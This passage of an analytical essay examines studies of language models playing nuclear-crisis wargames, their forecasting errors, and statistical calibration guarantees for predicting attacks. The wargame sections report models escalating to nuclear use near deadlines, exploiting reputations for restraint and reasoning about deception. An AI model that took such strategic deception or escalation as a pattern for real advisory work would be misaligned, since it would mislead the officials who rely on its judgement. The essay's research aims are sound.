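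The models chose actions from a ladder of 30 options, each with a numerical value they could not see. The side that chose the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Once a model chose a nuclear-level option, even a verbal threat, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would replace the choice with an option one to three steps higher.

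### How accurate the forecasts were

Payne's main measure is the average distance on the ladder between the forecast and the opponent's actual move. The bias is the actual value minus the forecast, so it is positive when the model underestimated its opponent's aggression.

| Forecaster | Forecasts (approximate) | Average error | Bias | Within 50 points | 200 or more points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
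| Claude Sonnet 4 | 190 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 280 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 180 | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

The main text reports the average errors as coming from the open-ended games, but the appendix gives the same figures for the whole tournament. The appendix is probably right, because 329 turns with two forecasts each make 658 forecasts, close to the table's total of about 650.

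These errors are hard to interpret because the ladder's steps are uneven. It runs from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. All 11 conventional options lie between 3 and 100, while neighbouring nuclear options can be 150 points apart. An error of about 85 points could mean predicting a diplomatic protest (3) when the opponent launches air strikes deep inside the country (90), yet it is smaller than the single step from threatening a nuclear strike (350) to carrying out a limited one (450). A model that forecast large military exercises (40) before a full-scale assault (80) would be 40 points out, and its forecast would count as exact under the appendix's criteria. A government watching troops gather on its border most needs to distinguish exercises from an assault, but readers can't tell from the published figures how well the models did this.

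The errors aren't strictly comparable either, because the models faced different opponents and conditions. About 80 of GPT-5.2's 280 forecasts came from its 40-turn game against itself, in which neither side went further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Unlike Claude, Gemini played most of its games under a deadline. Payne also gives no simple benchmark, such as the error from always forecasting that the opponent will repeat its last move, so it is impossible to say whether an error of 85 points is good.

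Payne also does not report how often the high-confidence forecasts were right compared with the others. That comparison would show whether confidence was informative, but it couldn't establish calibration, because nobody attached a percentage to "high", "medium" or "low". Other researchers could make the comparison, since the results are online. Payne does call for simulations to be "properly calibrated", but uses the phrase to mean comparing the models' reasoning with human reasoning.

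### Forecasting restraint from an opponent about to lose

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons and won far more often when games had deadlines. In open-ended games, it lost all four contests with other models and used a nuclear weapon in one of six appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself. Under deadlines, it used nuclear weapons in all eight appearances and won six. Its opponents were still predicting milder action when it used them.

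| Scenario and turn | Forecaster | Forecast of GPT-5.2's move | GPT-5.2's choice | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standoff, turn 11 of 12 | Claude | Nuclear demonstration (250) | Threat to destroy cities (850) | 600 |
| Mineral race, turn 15 of 15 | Claude | Major conventional operations (80) | Limited nuclear strike (450) | 370 |
| Regime survival, turn 19 of 20 | Gemini | All-out conventional war (100) | Several nuclear strikes (725) | 625 |
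| First-strike fear, turn 5 of 15 | Gemini | Nuclear threat (350) | Final nuclear warning (950) | 600 |

In the last two games, an accident then turned GPT-5.2's choice into strategic nuclear war.

Failures like these barely change an average. One 600-point error among Claude's 190 forecasts raises its average error by only about three points, even though that forecast could decide a game.

Claude and Gemini had each identified the danger in one of these games. In the standoff, Claude was close to winning and wrote that GPT-5.2 had internal constraints on nuclear use, but that "desperation may override those constraints". In the first-strike game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a strategic strike. Payne concludes that the models identified the warning signs but turned them into forecasts of restraint. "Restraint" fits the first-strike game only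 loosely, because Gemini predicted a nuclear threat there.

The forecasts may also have been less inconsistent than they look, because each model had to name a single action. If Gemini had assigned a 40% probability to a nuclear threat and 30% to a strategic strike, the threat would have been the right action to name. A probability for each option would have shown whether Gemini had ruled out the strike or ranked it second.

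For most of a game, past restraint was good evidence of future restraint, because a losing side always had another turn in which to recover. Near the deadline, a state with the same record was about to lose for good. GPT-5.2 gave this reason in the mineral race, writing that "there is no future turn to recover". A forecaster who tracked only its behaviour would have seen the same evidence as before, but this time a nuclear strike followed. The relation between evidence and outcome had changed, and in the tests described earlier, adjusting for the new conditions did not fix this kind of shift.

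The scenario gave both sides the deadline. A better forecast would have started from what GPT-5.2 stood to lose by waiting and put less weight on its last five turns. But nothing earlier in a game could show how an opponent would behave at the end. Governments have the same difficulty predicting a leader who faces a one-off deadline, such as the expiry of a treaty or the arrival of an enemy's new weapons.

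Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint but leaves open whether it did so deliberately. There is little evidence that it planned to. On the last turn of the regime-survival game, GPT-5.2 announced strikes at level 725 and then chose that level. Gemini was surprised partly because the rules hid the announcement until both sides had moved. GPT-5.2's stated reasons were that it was losing and running out of time, and it did not mention lulling Gemini. If GPT-5.2 decided on the strikes only when defeat was near, Gemini could not have discovered a plan ten turns earlier.

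### Projection and self-knowledge

Projection means assuming that an opponent reasons as you do. Payne's main example is how GPT-5.2 interpreted Claude's behavior. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but at higher levels 60% to 70% of its moves went further than its announcements. GPT-5.2, which prioritized consistency, attributed this to "poor self-calibration" and did not identify it as a possible tactic, and it lost that game decisively.

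The biases in the accuracy table give some support to the idea that models project their own tendencies onto opponents. GPT-5.2, the most restrained model in open-ended play, predicted too much restraint, and the erratic Gemini predicted too much aggression. Claude doesn't fit this pattern, since it escalated readily but its predictions had almost no bias. Payne illustrates projection with quotations but does not count how often it happened. Researchers could easily test for it directly by putting each model in its opponent's position, recording what it chose, and checking whether its forecasts were closer to that choice than to the opponent's actual move.

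Some of the models' apparent insight came from their instructions. On the third turn of one game, GPT-5.2 described Gemini's leadership as showing "erratic, dramatic gestures and dangerously high risk tolerance". Payne lists this among assessments that emerged "organically", but the game's standard briefing on that leader already contained the words "erratic", "dramatic gestures" and "dangerously high". An intelligence agency could easily make the same mistake if its analysts gave a model their own profile of a foreign leader and then took the model's agreement as confirmation.

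The models also misread accidents. The 46 accidents affected about 7% of all moves. Only the side that had an accident knew the move was unintended, and no model ever told its opponent. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote of a "consistent escalation bias". Accidents also limit the accuracy of any forecast, because a model that read its opponent's intention perfectly would still mispredict the action whenever chance changed it.

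Describing a weakness in their own judgment did little to help the models correct it. In one open-ended game, GPT-5.2 wrote that it could "calibrate uncertainty" but had not turned this into better predictions, and it continued to underestimate its opponents. Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks" of escalating, then threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the same turn. Officials who read such a caveat beside an estimate might reasonably assume that the model had already adjusted the estimate for it, but in these games that assumption would often have been wrong.

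### Limits of the simulation

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that the models would soon be out of date. Newer versions have since replaced all three. The evidence that deadlines affected GPT-5.2 is stronger for nuclear use than for wins. GPT-5.2 won none of four games without a deadline and six of eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Its nuclear use rose from one of six appearances without a deadline to all eight with one, and the corresponding probability is about 0.3%, treating each appearance as independent.

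It is harder to show that the deadlines caused the change, because each scenario either always had one or never did. The briefings may also have encouraged escalation. The regime-survival briefing warned leaders of imprisonment or execution and told them that "all options must be considered". The first-strike briefing said that the side that hesitated faced annihilation, and GPT-5.2 escalated in that scenario ten turns before the limit. Payne accepts that the effects can't be fully separated. GPT-5.2 reportedly held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario that had no enforced deadline, which suggests that the deadline mattered, but the paper gives no figures for those rounds. Running every scenario with and without a deadline would settle the question.

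The game's rules favoured escalation. More escalatory moves gained territory, and a nuclear strike on the final turn had no consequences. A real leader would face retaliation, ruined cities and angry allies, so a real deadline might change behaviour much less. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, adds that accidents could only make moves more aggressive and produced two of the three strategic nuclear wars. It also points out that although nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games, the study's most quoted result, even the most aggressive model used them or threatened cities in at most 11% of its moves.

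Panda and Reddie (2026) raise a more basic objection in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, arguing that games between models provide data about models and very little about people. They expect models to escalate because the classic texts on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, and because governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. If so, a model that learned about a real adversary from such texts should tend to overestimate the adversary's aggression. In Payne's games, Gemini overestimated its opponents' aggression but GPT-5.2 underestimated it, so the training texts can't be the whole explanation.

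### Other wargames and human players

Earlier studies mostly examined what models would do themselves. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models and found that all of them escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in rare cases to nuclear use. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and could not properly account for differences between opponents. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are several generations old.

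The closest thing to a replication of Payne's study gave a different result. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had models play two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The models set their own goals, described their moves freely, and avoided war. They still avoided war when the researchers gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they can't say whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

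Their third game shows a problem with predicting an adversary by having a model play its part. The analyst first has to write down what the adversary wants. If the analyst tells the model that it must win and it then attacks, the attack mostly reflects the analyst's own assumption about the adversary's intentions. Free-form games can add another difficulty when a language model also decides what each move achieves. Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* that the model's words then determine both what a player attempts and what happens in the simulated world. Payne avoided this by calculating the results with fixed formulas.

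A model's answer can depend as much on which country the adversary is as on the situation it faces. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend an action in 76 crisis scenarios, changing only which nuclear-armed state had to decide. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Real differences in doctrine might justify some of that gap, but there were no correct answers to check against. In a sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The pledge is sensible evidence about China's policy, but a model that relied on such pledges would fail to predict when a government was about to break one.

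The models' answers also varied between runs. They gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, they chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an official who asked once could get either. The language of the prompt can also change the result. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

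Comparisons with human players give little reason to treat a model's own choice as a forecast of what a person would choose. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of business students who had played four crisis simulations at American universities. In the first round, each model matched the students' choices between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second round, after the scenarios had progressed, the range fell to between 16% and 33%. Each decision had three to six options, so picking at random would match between 17% and 33% of the time, which means the models did about as well as chance in the second round.

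The models agreed with the students most in a simulated wildfire and least in a dispute over the Arctic, where the players were rivals. The models' explanations stressed stability and cooperation, with what Solopova and colleagues call "limited adversarial reasoning". Payne's models reasoned about deception constantly, but they had to state every turn how far they trusted their opponent. The students were not national leaders, and each country's choices came from a single group. Two groups of students might also have disagreed much of the time, but the study did not measure how often.

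## What calibration guarantees promise

Some forecasting methods come with a mathematical proof that they will not be wrong more often than a chosen rate, even when the underlying model is bad. The best known is the coverage guarantee, in which the method lists possible outcomes and the list is proven to contain the true outcome at least a given share of the time. These proofs are correct, but they don't solve the problem of having too few attacks to check a model's record. They depend on assumptions that a crisis can easily break, and a method can meet some of the guarantees while missing every attack.

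### A guarantee built from 99 past crises

The most widely used method is conformal prediction, which works with any model. Suppose B's model divides its probability among four outcomes: an attack, a blockade, a bluff and an exercise that ends on schedule. B has records of 99 past crises that it did not use to train the model, and it wants lists that omit the true outcome at most 10% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the procedure:

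1. For each past crisis, B takes the probability the model gave to what actually happened and subtracts it from 1. The result is that crisis's score. If the model gave 70% to a bluff and A was bluffing, the score is 0.3. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
2. B sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest.
3. B takes the 90th score as its threshold. With n past cases and a permitted error rate of α, the rule is to take the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
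4. In the new crisis, B lists every outcome whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

If the 90th score is 0.85, the list contains every outcome the model gives at least 15%. If the model now gives 55% to an exercise, 25% to a bluff, 12% to a blockade and 8% to an attack, B's list is "exercise or bluff".

The guarantee follows from ranking the new crisis's still unknown score together with the 99 old ones. If the new crisis is the same kind of case as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the list contains the true outcome.

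This argument holds even if the model is bad. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were random noise, the lists would still contain the truth often enough, but only because each would be a large random selection of outcomes. A bad model makes the lists longer and less useful, but not wrong more often. The 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 crises that B might have had. For any particular 99, the true rate will usually be between about 83% and 95%.

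The proof assumes what statisticians call exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the past and new cases is equally likely, so nobody could pick out the new one from its score. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that exchangeable cases need not be independent. For example, if A's leader has a fixed but unknown appetite for risk, that leader's crises will resemble one another but can still be exchangeable. If the leader learns from each crisis, or A finds out how B's model works, later crises differ from earlier ones and the proof no longer applies. It also doesn't apply if B's 99 crises include routine exercises but officials consult the model only when alarmed.

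### How a valid guarantee can miss every attack

Suppose attacks occur in 0.1% of cases. Always answering "no attack" is right 99.9% of the time, so it meets a 99% coverage guarantee but misses every attack. Conformal prediction can end up doing nearly the same. With 999 past cases, one of which was an attack, the threshold for 99% coverage is the 990th lowest score. The size of the nine highest scores doesn't affect the threshold, and an attack that the model did not predict will be one of those nine.

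Conflict data show the same problem. In *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict*, Randahl, Williams and Hegre (2024) applied conformal prediction, with a target of 90% coverage, to one of the VIEWS models, which predicted deaths in each country and month from 2000 to 2022. The great majority of those months had no deaths.

| Method | All months | Months without deaths | Months with deaths |
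|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all cases | 92% | 98% | 52% |
| Separate thresholds for zero and non-zero months | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The single threshold met the overall target but failed in almost half of the months that mattered. Separate thresholds fixed this but widened the ranges. Randahl and colleagues assigned months to training and testing at random, which makes the cases exchangeable by design, and they acknowledge that real forecasting probably breaks exchangeability. When they split the data by date instead, coverage was still nearly correct, but slightly too low for extreme death tolls. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) reports the same failure and the same remedy in computer searches for new drugs, so the problem is not limited to conflict.

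To guarantee coverage among attacks, B has to set a threshold for "attack" using only past attacks. With eight of them and a 90% target, the threshold should be the score at position 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9, but there are only eight scores. B can then keep the guarantee only by putting "attack" on every list, which gives a minister no information. According to *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025), the minimum number of cases is 1/α − 1, so an informative answer needs at least 9 comparable attacks for 90% coverage and 99 for 99%.

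Nine attacks would meet the minimum but work badly. The threshold would be the highest of the nine scores, which comes from the attack the model considered least likely. If the model gave that attack a probability of 0.2%, B would have to list "attack" in every crisis where the model puts the probability of attack at 0.2% or more, which might be most of them. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of nine attacks, and there is about a 13% chance that B's nine will produce true coverage below 80%.

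A government could find 99 attacks by pooling wars from around the world since 1945, but it would then be assuming that A's next attack is exchangeable with all of them. This is the same problem as choosing a reference class.

A detector can meet the guarantee and still give mostly false alarms. B's detector from the earlier example has at least 90% coverage for both outcomes, yet only 1.8% of its alarms are right. Coverage among attacks is the chance of a warning when an attack is coming, but a minister needs to know the chance of an attack once there has been a warning.

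### Outcomes with no precedent

In *Predicted Class Correction*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) estimate a threshold for an outcome that has no past cases, using the model's internal weights, which indicate how easily the model confuses one category with others. They tested the method on photographs in 1,000 categories after removing all the threshold-setting examples for 300 of them. Coverage of the worst-covered category rose by about 6 percentage points, and none of the eight other methods they tried produced a clear improvement.

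This is progress, but it may not help much with crises. The method learned from hundreds of other categories and still worked with 100, but a crisis has only a handful of possible outcomes. Its proof also applies only to average coverage across the categories that have data. Octadion and colleagues found that with fewer than about 35 test cases per category, nobody could demonstrate an improvement in the worst category, even by using the correct answers to set the thresholds. A government with data on only a dozen past attacks might therefore be unable to tell whether a better method had improved its estimates.

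*Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues, 2026) adapted conformal prediction to monthly conflict records from 191 countries. The method lists possible sequences of peace, escalation, war and de-escalation over the coming months. In 86 countries with varied histories, the lists included the actual sequence at close to the target rate.

For Sweden, which was at peace in all 420 months of the data, the lists were full of sequences that ended in conflict. They looked much the same when the method had only six months of data. The method judges a possible future by comparing it with rearrangements of the past. A record of unbroken peace contains no wars to compare, so the method can't rule out futures that end in war. The guarantee still held, but the forecast was useless. The other 105 countries had similarly monotonous records, nearly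 all of them peaceful. An ordinary statistical model fitted to the Swedish data had the opposite fault, predicting peace with no uncertainty.

### When conditions change

Weighted conformal prediction can handle a known change in the model's inputs. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) describes the method, which weights each past case by the ratio of how common such cases are now to how common they were in the old data. If large deployments used to make up 5% of cases and now make up 20%, each past case with a large deployment gets a weight of 4.

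This works only if the new cases resemble some of the old ones. Suppose every crisis now involves more than 100,000 troops, and only three of B's 99 past crises did. The other 96 get a weight of zero, and the three and the new case each get 25% of the total. Because the new case's score is unknown, the method has to allow for it being the highest. Its 25% weight exceeds the permitted error of 10%, so B has to list every outcome. If no past crisis was that large, the weights don't exist.

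*KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the guarantee is exact only when the weights are known, and in practice B would have to estimate them. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives guarantees that allow for estimated weights. It also shows that cruder bounds, based on the largest weight, can waste much of the data. In one example, a rare type of case gets a weight of about 21 and almost everything else about 1, so these bounds treat the data set as 21 times smaller than it is. But all these methods assume that the same evidence still implies the same chance of attack, and an opponent that stages false preparations breaks that assumption.

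Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about how the world changes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the method after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, αₜ the working error rate for forecast t, and errₜ is 1 if the list missed the outcome and 0 if it didn't. The step size γ controls the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10% and the authors' γ of 0.005, a miss lowers the working error rate by 0.45 percentage points, which makes later lists longer, while a success raises it by 0.05 points. Whatever events follow, and even if an opponent chooses them, the average error rate over T forecasts differs from the target by at most:

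(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ × T)

With these numbers the limit is 181/T, so B would need 18,100 forecasts, or about 50 years of daily forecasts, before its error rate was guaranteed to be within one percentage point of 10%. A larger γ reduces the number of forecasts needed but makes the lists swing between too long and too short. In Gibbs and Candès' tests on share prices, the method kept its coverage near 90% through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed threshold failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. Every trading day provided a new outcome to learn from, and large price swings were common enough to affect the average.

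The proof covers only that average. Basarkar and colleagues observe that a forecaster could meet a 90% coverage target exactly by listing every possible outcome 90% of the time and none the other 10%. A method that misses one outcome in ten can also miss the only attack in its record. Later versions adapt faster. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) keeps coverage close to the target within shorter periods, and *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises its earlier predictions as new data arrive. Their guarantees still apply to averages over many forecasts.

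Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) proved in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that an overly strict long-run guarantee makes individual forecasts worse. Over 10,000 forecasts, an ideal method with exactly a 10% chance of missing each time will typically miss about 30 more or fewer than 1,000 times by luck. If the guarantee requires the average error to shrink faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts, the method has to compensate for luck, for example by lengthening its lists after a bad run even though nothing has changed. Guarantees no stricter than 1/√T avoid this problem, apart from constant factors.

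### Guarantees for named groups

A model can be calibrated overall but badly wrong about an identifiable type of crisis. Suppose it gives a 20% chance of attack in each of 200 crises, and 40 end in attack. The adversary had an ally's support in 100 of the crises, and 35 of those ended in attack. It had no such support in the other 100, and five of those ended in attack. The 20% forecast matches the overall rate, but it is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

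*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a list. The groups can overlap, so one crisis might belong to "A has an ally's support", "A has mobilised" and "winter". To be multicalibrated in this example, the model would have to replace its 20% with 35% and 5%, which would also improve its discrimination.

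Each group needs enough past cases. Checking a 20% forecast to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 cases in which the model gave that forecast. A group such as "crises under A's present leader" may contain only three. As with the expected calibration error, averaging can hide large errors in such small groups, so *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) also reports the error within the worst group, whatever its size. Someone must also define each group in advance, and an attacker who wants surprise will look for an approach that nobody has listed.

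### Why nobody can guarantee a single case

A minister facing one crisis wants a guarantee for that crisis, but a guarantee about the average across cases doesn't provide one. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall and for none under 25, as long as they were right for more than 95% of everyone else.

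Earlier researchers had proved that, without assumptions about the data, a method can't guarantee coverage for every individual case unless it gives infinitely wide ranges. However much data there is, cases exactly like a given one might behave differently from all the others. Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. They proved that any method with this guarantee is essentially no better than one designed for 99.5% coverage overall, which usually means very wide ranges. For groups of 1%, the figure is 99.95%. Restricting the list of groups, as multicalibration does, makes useful guarantees possible again. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) is one of several recent attempts to find other guarantees between average coverage and coverage for every individual case.

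A similar limit applies to ranges for the probability of attack, such as "between 20% and 30%". Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, calculated how wide such ranges must be to contain the true probability 90% of the time without assumptions about the data. The result applies when no two cases are exactly alike, which is true of crises. For simplicity, the table uses the same true chance of attack for every crisis.

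| True chance of attack | Minimum average width of the range |
|---|---|
| 5% | 25 percentage points |
| 20% | 75 percentage points |
| 50% | 90 percentage points |

More data does not narrow these ranges. If every crisis has a 50% chance of attack, the records look the same as if A's leaders had firmly decided each time, for war in half the cases and peace in the other half. In the second case the true probabilities are 0% and 100%, so a range that covers the true probability in both cases has to reach those extremes. An analyst therefore cannot use records of outcomes to distinguish an opponent that has decided from one that has not, without assuming something about how similar crises relate to each other.

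A model can still have guaranteed calibration for groups of forecasts. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, proved that this requires sorting forecasts into bins. Suppose B's model gave a 10–20% chance of attack in 400 past cases, and 60 of them ended in attack. If the cases are exchangeable, B can say that attacks follow such forecasts about 15% of the time, give or take 3 or 4 points. Corrections that apply a smooth formula to every forecast, such as Platt scaling, may work well in practice but have no such guarantee.

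### Calibration against any sequence of events

In a 1998 paper, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can become calibrated against any sequence of events without knowing anything about what causes them. Even an opponent who chooses each event to spoil the forecaster's record can't prevent it. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that journals repeatedly rejected the paper because they thought the result "cannot be true", and that it took seven years to appear.

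The forecaster has to randomise, because an opponent who knew a fixed forecasting rule could attack whenever the forecast was below 50% and hold back otherwise. Attacks would then follow every low forecast and no high one. With randomisation, the opponent can know the forecaster's method and entire history but not its next forecast.

Hart gives a simple proof using a game with a fixed number of months, in which the forecaster chooses among a few probabilities, such as 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Hart first assumes that the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, including the odds of any random choice. The forecaster can then state each month's true chance of attack, rounded to the nearest permitted number. Over enough months, the law of large numbers brings the frequencies close to the forecasts. Every strategy the opponent might use therefore has a reply that produces good calibration.

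The next step uses John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, which applies to finite games in which both sides can randomise. If one side has a reply to each of the other's strategies that achieves a certain result, then it also has a single strategy that achieves that result against all of them. The forecaster therefore has a single method that produces good calibration whatever the opponent does. Hart compares this step to concluding that all children have the same mother because every child has a mother. Such reasoning is normally a fallacy, but it is valid here because the game meets the theorem's conditions.

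Hart also shows that N³ forecasts are enough to bring the expected average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies down to 1/N. So 1,000 forecasts, or 83 years of monthly ones, are enough for a gap of 10 percentage points, and a million for a gap of one point.

In the classical result, total calibration error over T forecasts grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. That bound stood for more than two decades, until a team led by Dagan reduced the exponent by an unspecified amount in 2025. Dai and Fishelson (2026) proved the first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.6629, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*. Over a million forecasts, this lowers the bound by about 5%, ignoring constant factors, so it matters much more to theory than to people who need a calibrated warning system.

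The theorem assumes that the opponent acts without seeing the current forecast. If B draws a high forecast and mobilises because of it, and A responds to the mobilisation, the outcome depends on the forecast and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Passing the test without knowing anything

A forecaster who knows nothing about A can still be calibrated, so calibration alone is not evidence of knowledge. Suppose A attacks every second month. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, because half of those months bring an attack. A second forecaster who has noticed the pattern and alternates between 0% and 100% is also perfectly calibrated, but only the second can tell B when to call up its reserves. Their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0, but a calibration test does not distinguish them. *Predictions as statements and decisions* describes constant 50% forecasts on such a sequence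 as "well calibrated but rather poor".

A tester could catch the first forecaster by checking the even-numbered months separately. But *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (2020) notes that other researchers extended Foster and Vohra's result to tests on chosen subsets of the periods, so a forecaster who knew which months the tester would check could prepare for them. Alvaro Sandroni proved a much broader result in 2003, which *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) recounts. If a test based on a limited record is likely to pass an expert who knows the true probabilities, then an ignorant forecaster can also find a strategy that is likely to pass it, whatever happens. These theorems concern forecasters who try to beat a test, but developers who tune a model until its calibration error is low could unintentionally get a similar result.

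*A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs a test that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing, a property that many standard tests, including calibration, lack. The 2013 paper constructs such a test using only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes that followed, but it must assume that the data are exchangeable.

Another approach is to compare forecasters with each other. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a cross-calibration test, which checks each forecaster separately for every combination of forecasts. In the months when the second forecaster forecasts 100%, the first one's 50% forecasts are followed by an attack every time, so the first forecaster fails. The test exposes ignorance only if one of the forecasters is well informed, and a government can't assume that about any of the models it is comparing. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the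 test with a contract whose payment depends on the outcome, and examines when informed forecasters will accept a contract that uninformed ones refuse.

Well-informed forecasters can also mislead while staying calibrated. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that an expert can pass a calibration test while combining different true estimates into one forecast, but not while exaggerating the risk on average. Suppose an intelligence service wants B to mobilise and knows that the minister will order it when the reported risk is at least 40%. Half of the crises carry a true risk of 10% and the other half 70%. If the service reports 40% every time, B mobilises in every crisis instead of half of them, and the service's record is perfectly calibrated. Its expected Brier score rises from 0.15 to 0.24, but the minister would notice this only by comparing the service with a forecaster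 who separated the two groups.

### Which guarantees a crisis allows

The table sets out what each guarantee assumes and whether a government trying to predict an attack by A could rely on it.

| Guarantee | Main assumptions | Does a crisis meet them? |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction: the list contains the true outcome in 90% of cases overall | Past and new cases are exchangeable | Doubtful, because opponents learn and officials consult the model in unusual cases |
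| Separate thresholds: 90% or 99% coverage among attacks | Exchangeable attacks, at least 9 or 99 of them | Only by pooling attacks by very different states |
| Weighted conformal prediction: 90% coverage after a shift in inputs | Known weights, similar past cases, and an unchanged relation between evidence and attack | Seldom, and not if A is faking or hiding preparations |
| Adaptive conformal inference: 90% coverage in the long run | An outcome after every forecast, and thousands of forecasts | Possibly for daily questions about A's forces, but not for attacks |
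| Multicalibration: calibration in every listed group | Groups named in advance, with enough comparable cases in each | Only for broad groups |
| Coverage or a narrow probability range for this crisis alone | Assumptions about how similar crises relate, since it is impossible without any | Nobody can verify them from outcomes alone |
| Foster and Vohra: calibration against any sequence of events | A does not see or react to the current forecast, and there are very many forecasts | Not if B acts on the forecast, and there are too few crises in any case |

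## What should be shown before a crisis decision relies on a model

No proof covers the single crisis that a government faces, so officials might insist that developers show in advance that a model will be reliable in it. The strictest version of this demand would keep models out of judgements about an opponent's intentions altogether:

1. Errors in a crisis can be irreversible.
2. Officials should trust a probability only if tests have shown it to be calibrated in the conditions in which they will use it.
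3. Crises are too few and too unlike one another for anyone to run such tests.
4. Models should therefore not inform judgements about whether an opponent will attack.

The premises all contain some truth, but they don't add up to the conclusion.

### What the premises support

Some crisis errors are irreversible, such as a needless strike on A, and others are easy to correct, such as a needless dispersal of aircraft. The stakes therefore justify a very high standard of evidence for some actions and a low one for others, as in the cost-loss rule. Missing an attack can also be irreversible, so B should be careful both in relying on a model and in refusing to consult one that could warn it in time.

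Officials need a calibrated model if they intend to take its number at face value, but a badly calibrated number can still settle some decisions. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of attack, and its record supports only a rough estimate that attacks follow such forecasts between 5% and 40% of the time. In the earlier example, dispersing aircraft was worthwhile above 1%, calling up reserves above 8% and striking first above 75%. B should disperse its aircraft, because even 5% is high enough, and should not strike, because even 40% is too low. Only the decision about the reserves depends on where in that range the true probability lies.

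A model can also be useful when nobody relies on its probability estimate. If it flags field hospitals near the border, an analyst can check the imagery to see whether they are there, regardless of how well the model is calibrated.

The best supported of the premises is that crises are scarce, but scarcity makes it much harder to confirm that a model is good than to discover that it is bad. As with the KGB stations, good scores on questions that resolve quickly would not show that a model is calibrated in a real crisis, but bad scores would be a good reason not to use it. An estimate that changed wildly after one false news report would be another.

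### People fail the same test

The argument's main weakness is that it would exclude people too. Nobody has shown that any minister, general or analyst is calibrated when predicting attacks by a hostile state, and most of the officials Friedman surveyed would have scored better by always answering 50%. A government has to act on somebody's estimate, even an unstated one, so it makes sense to ask whether its decisions would be better with the model than without it.

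This comparative standard is fairer but not easy to apply, partly because it requires choosing whom to compare the model with. Beating officials who do worse than always forecasting 50% would prove very little. A better comparison is with a team of specialists who review one another's forecasts and keep score, since a government could use such a team instead of the model.

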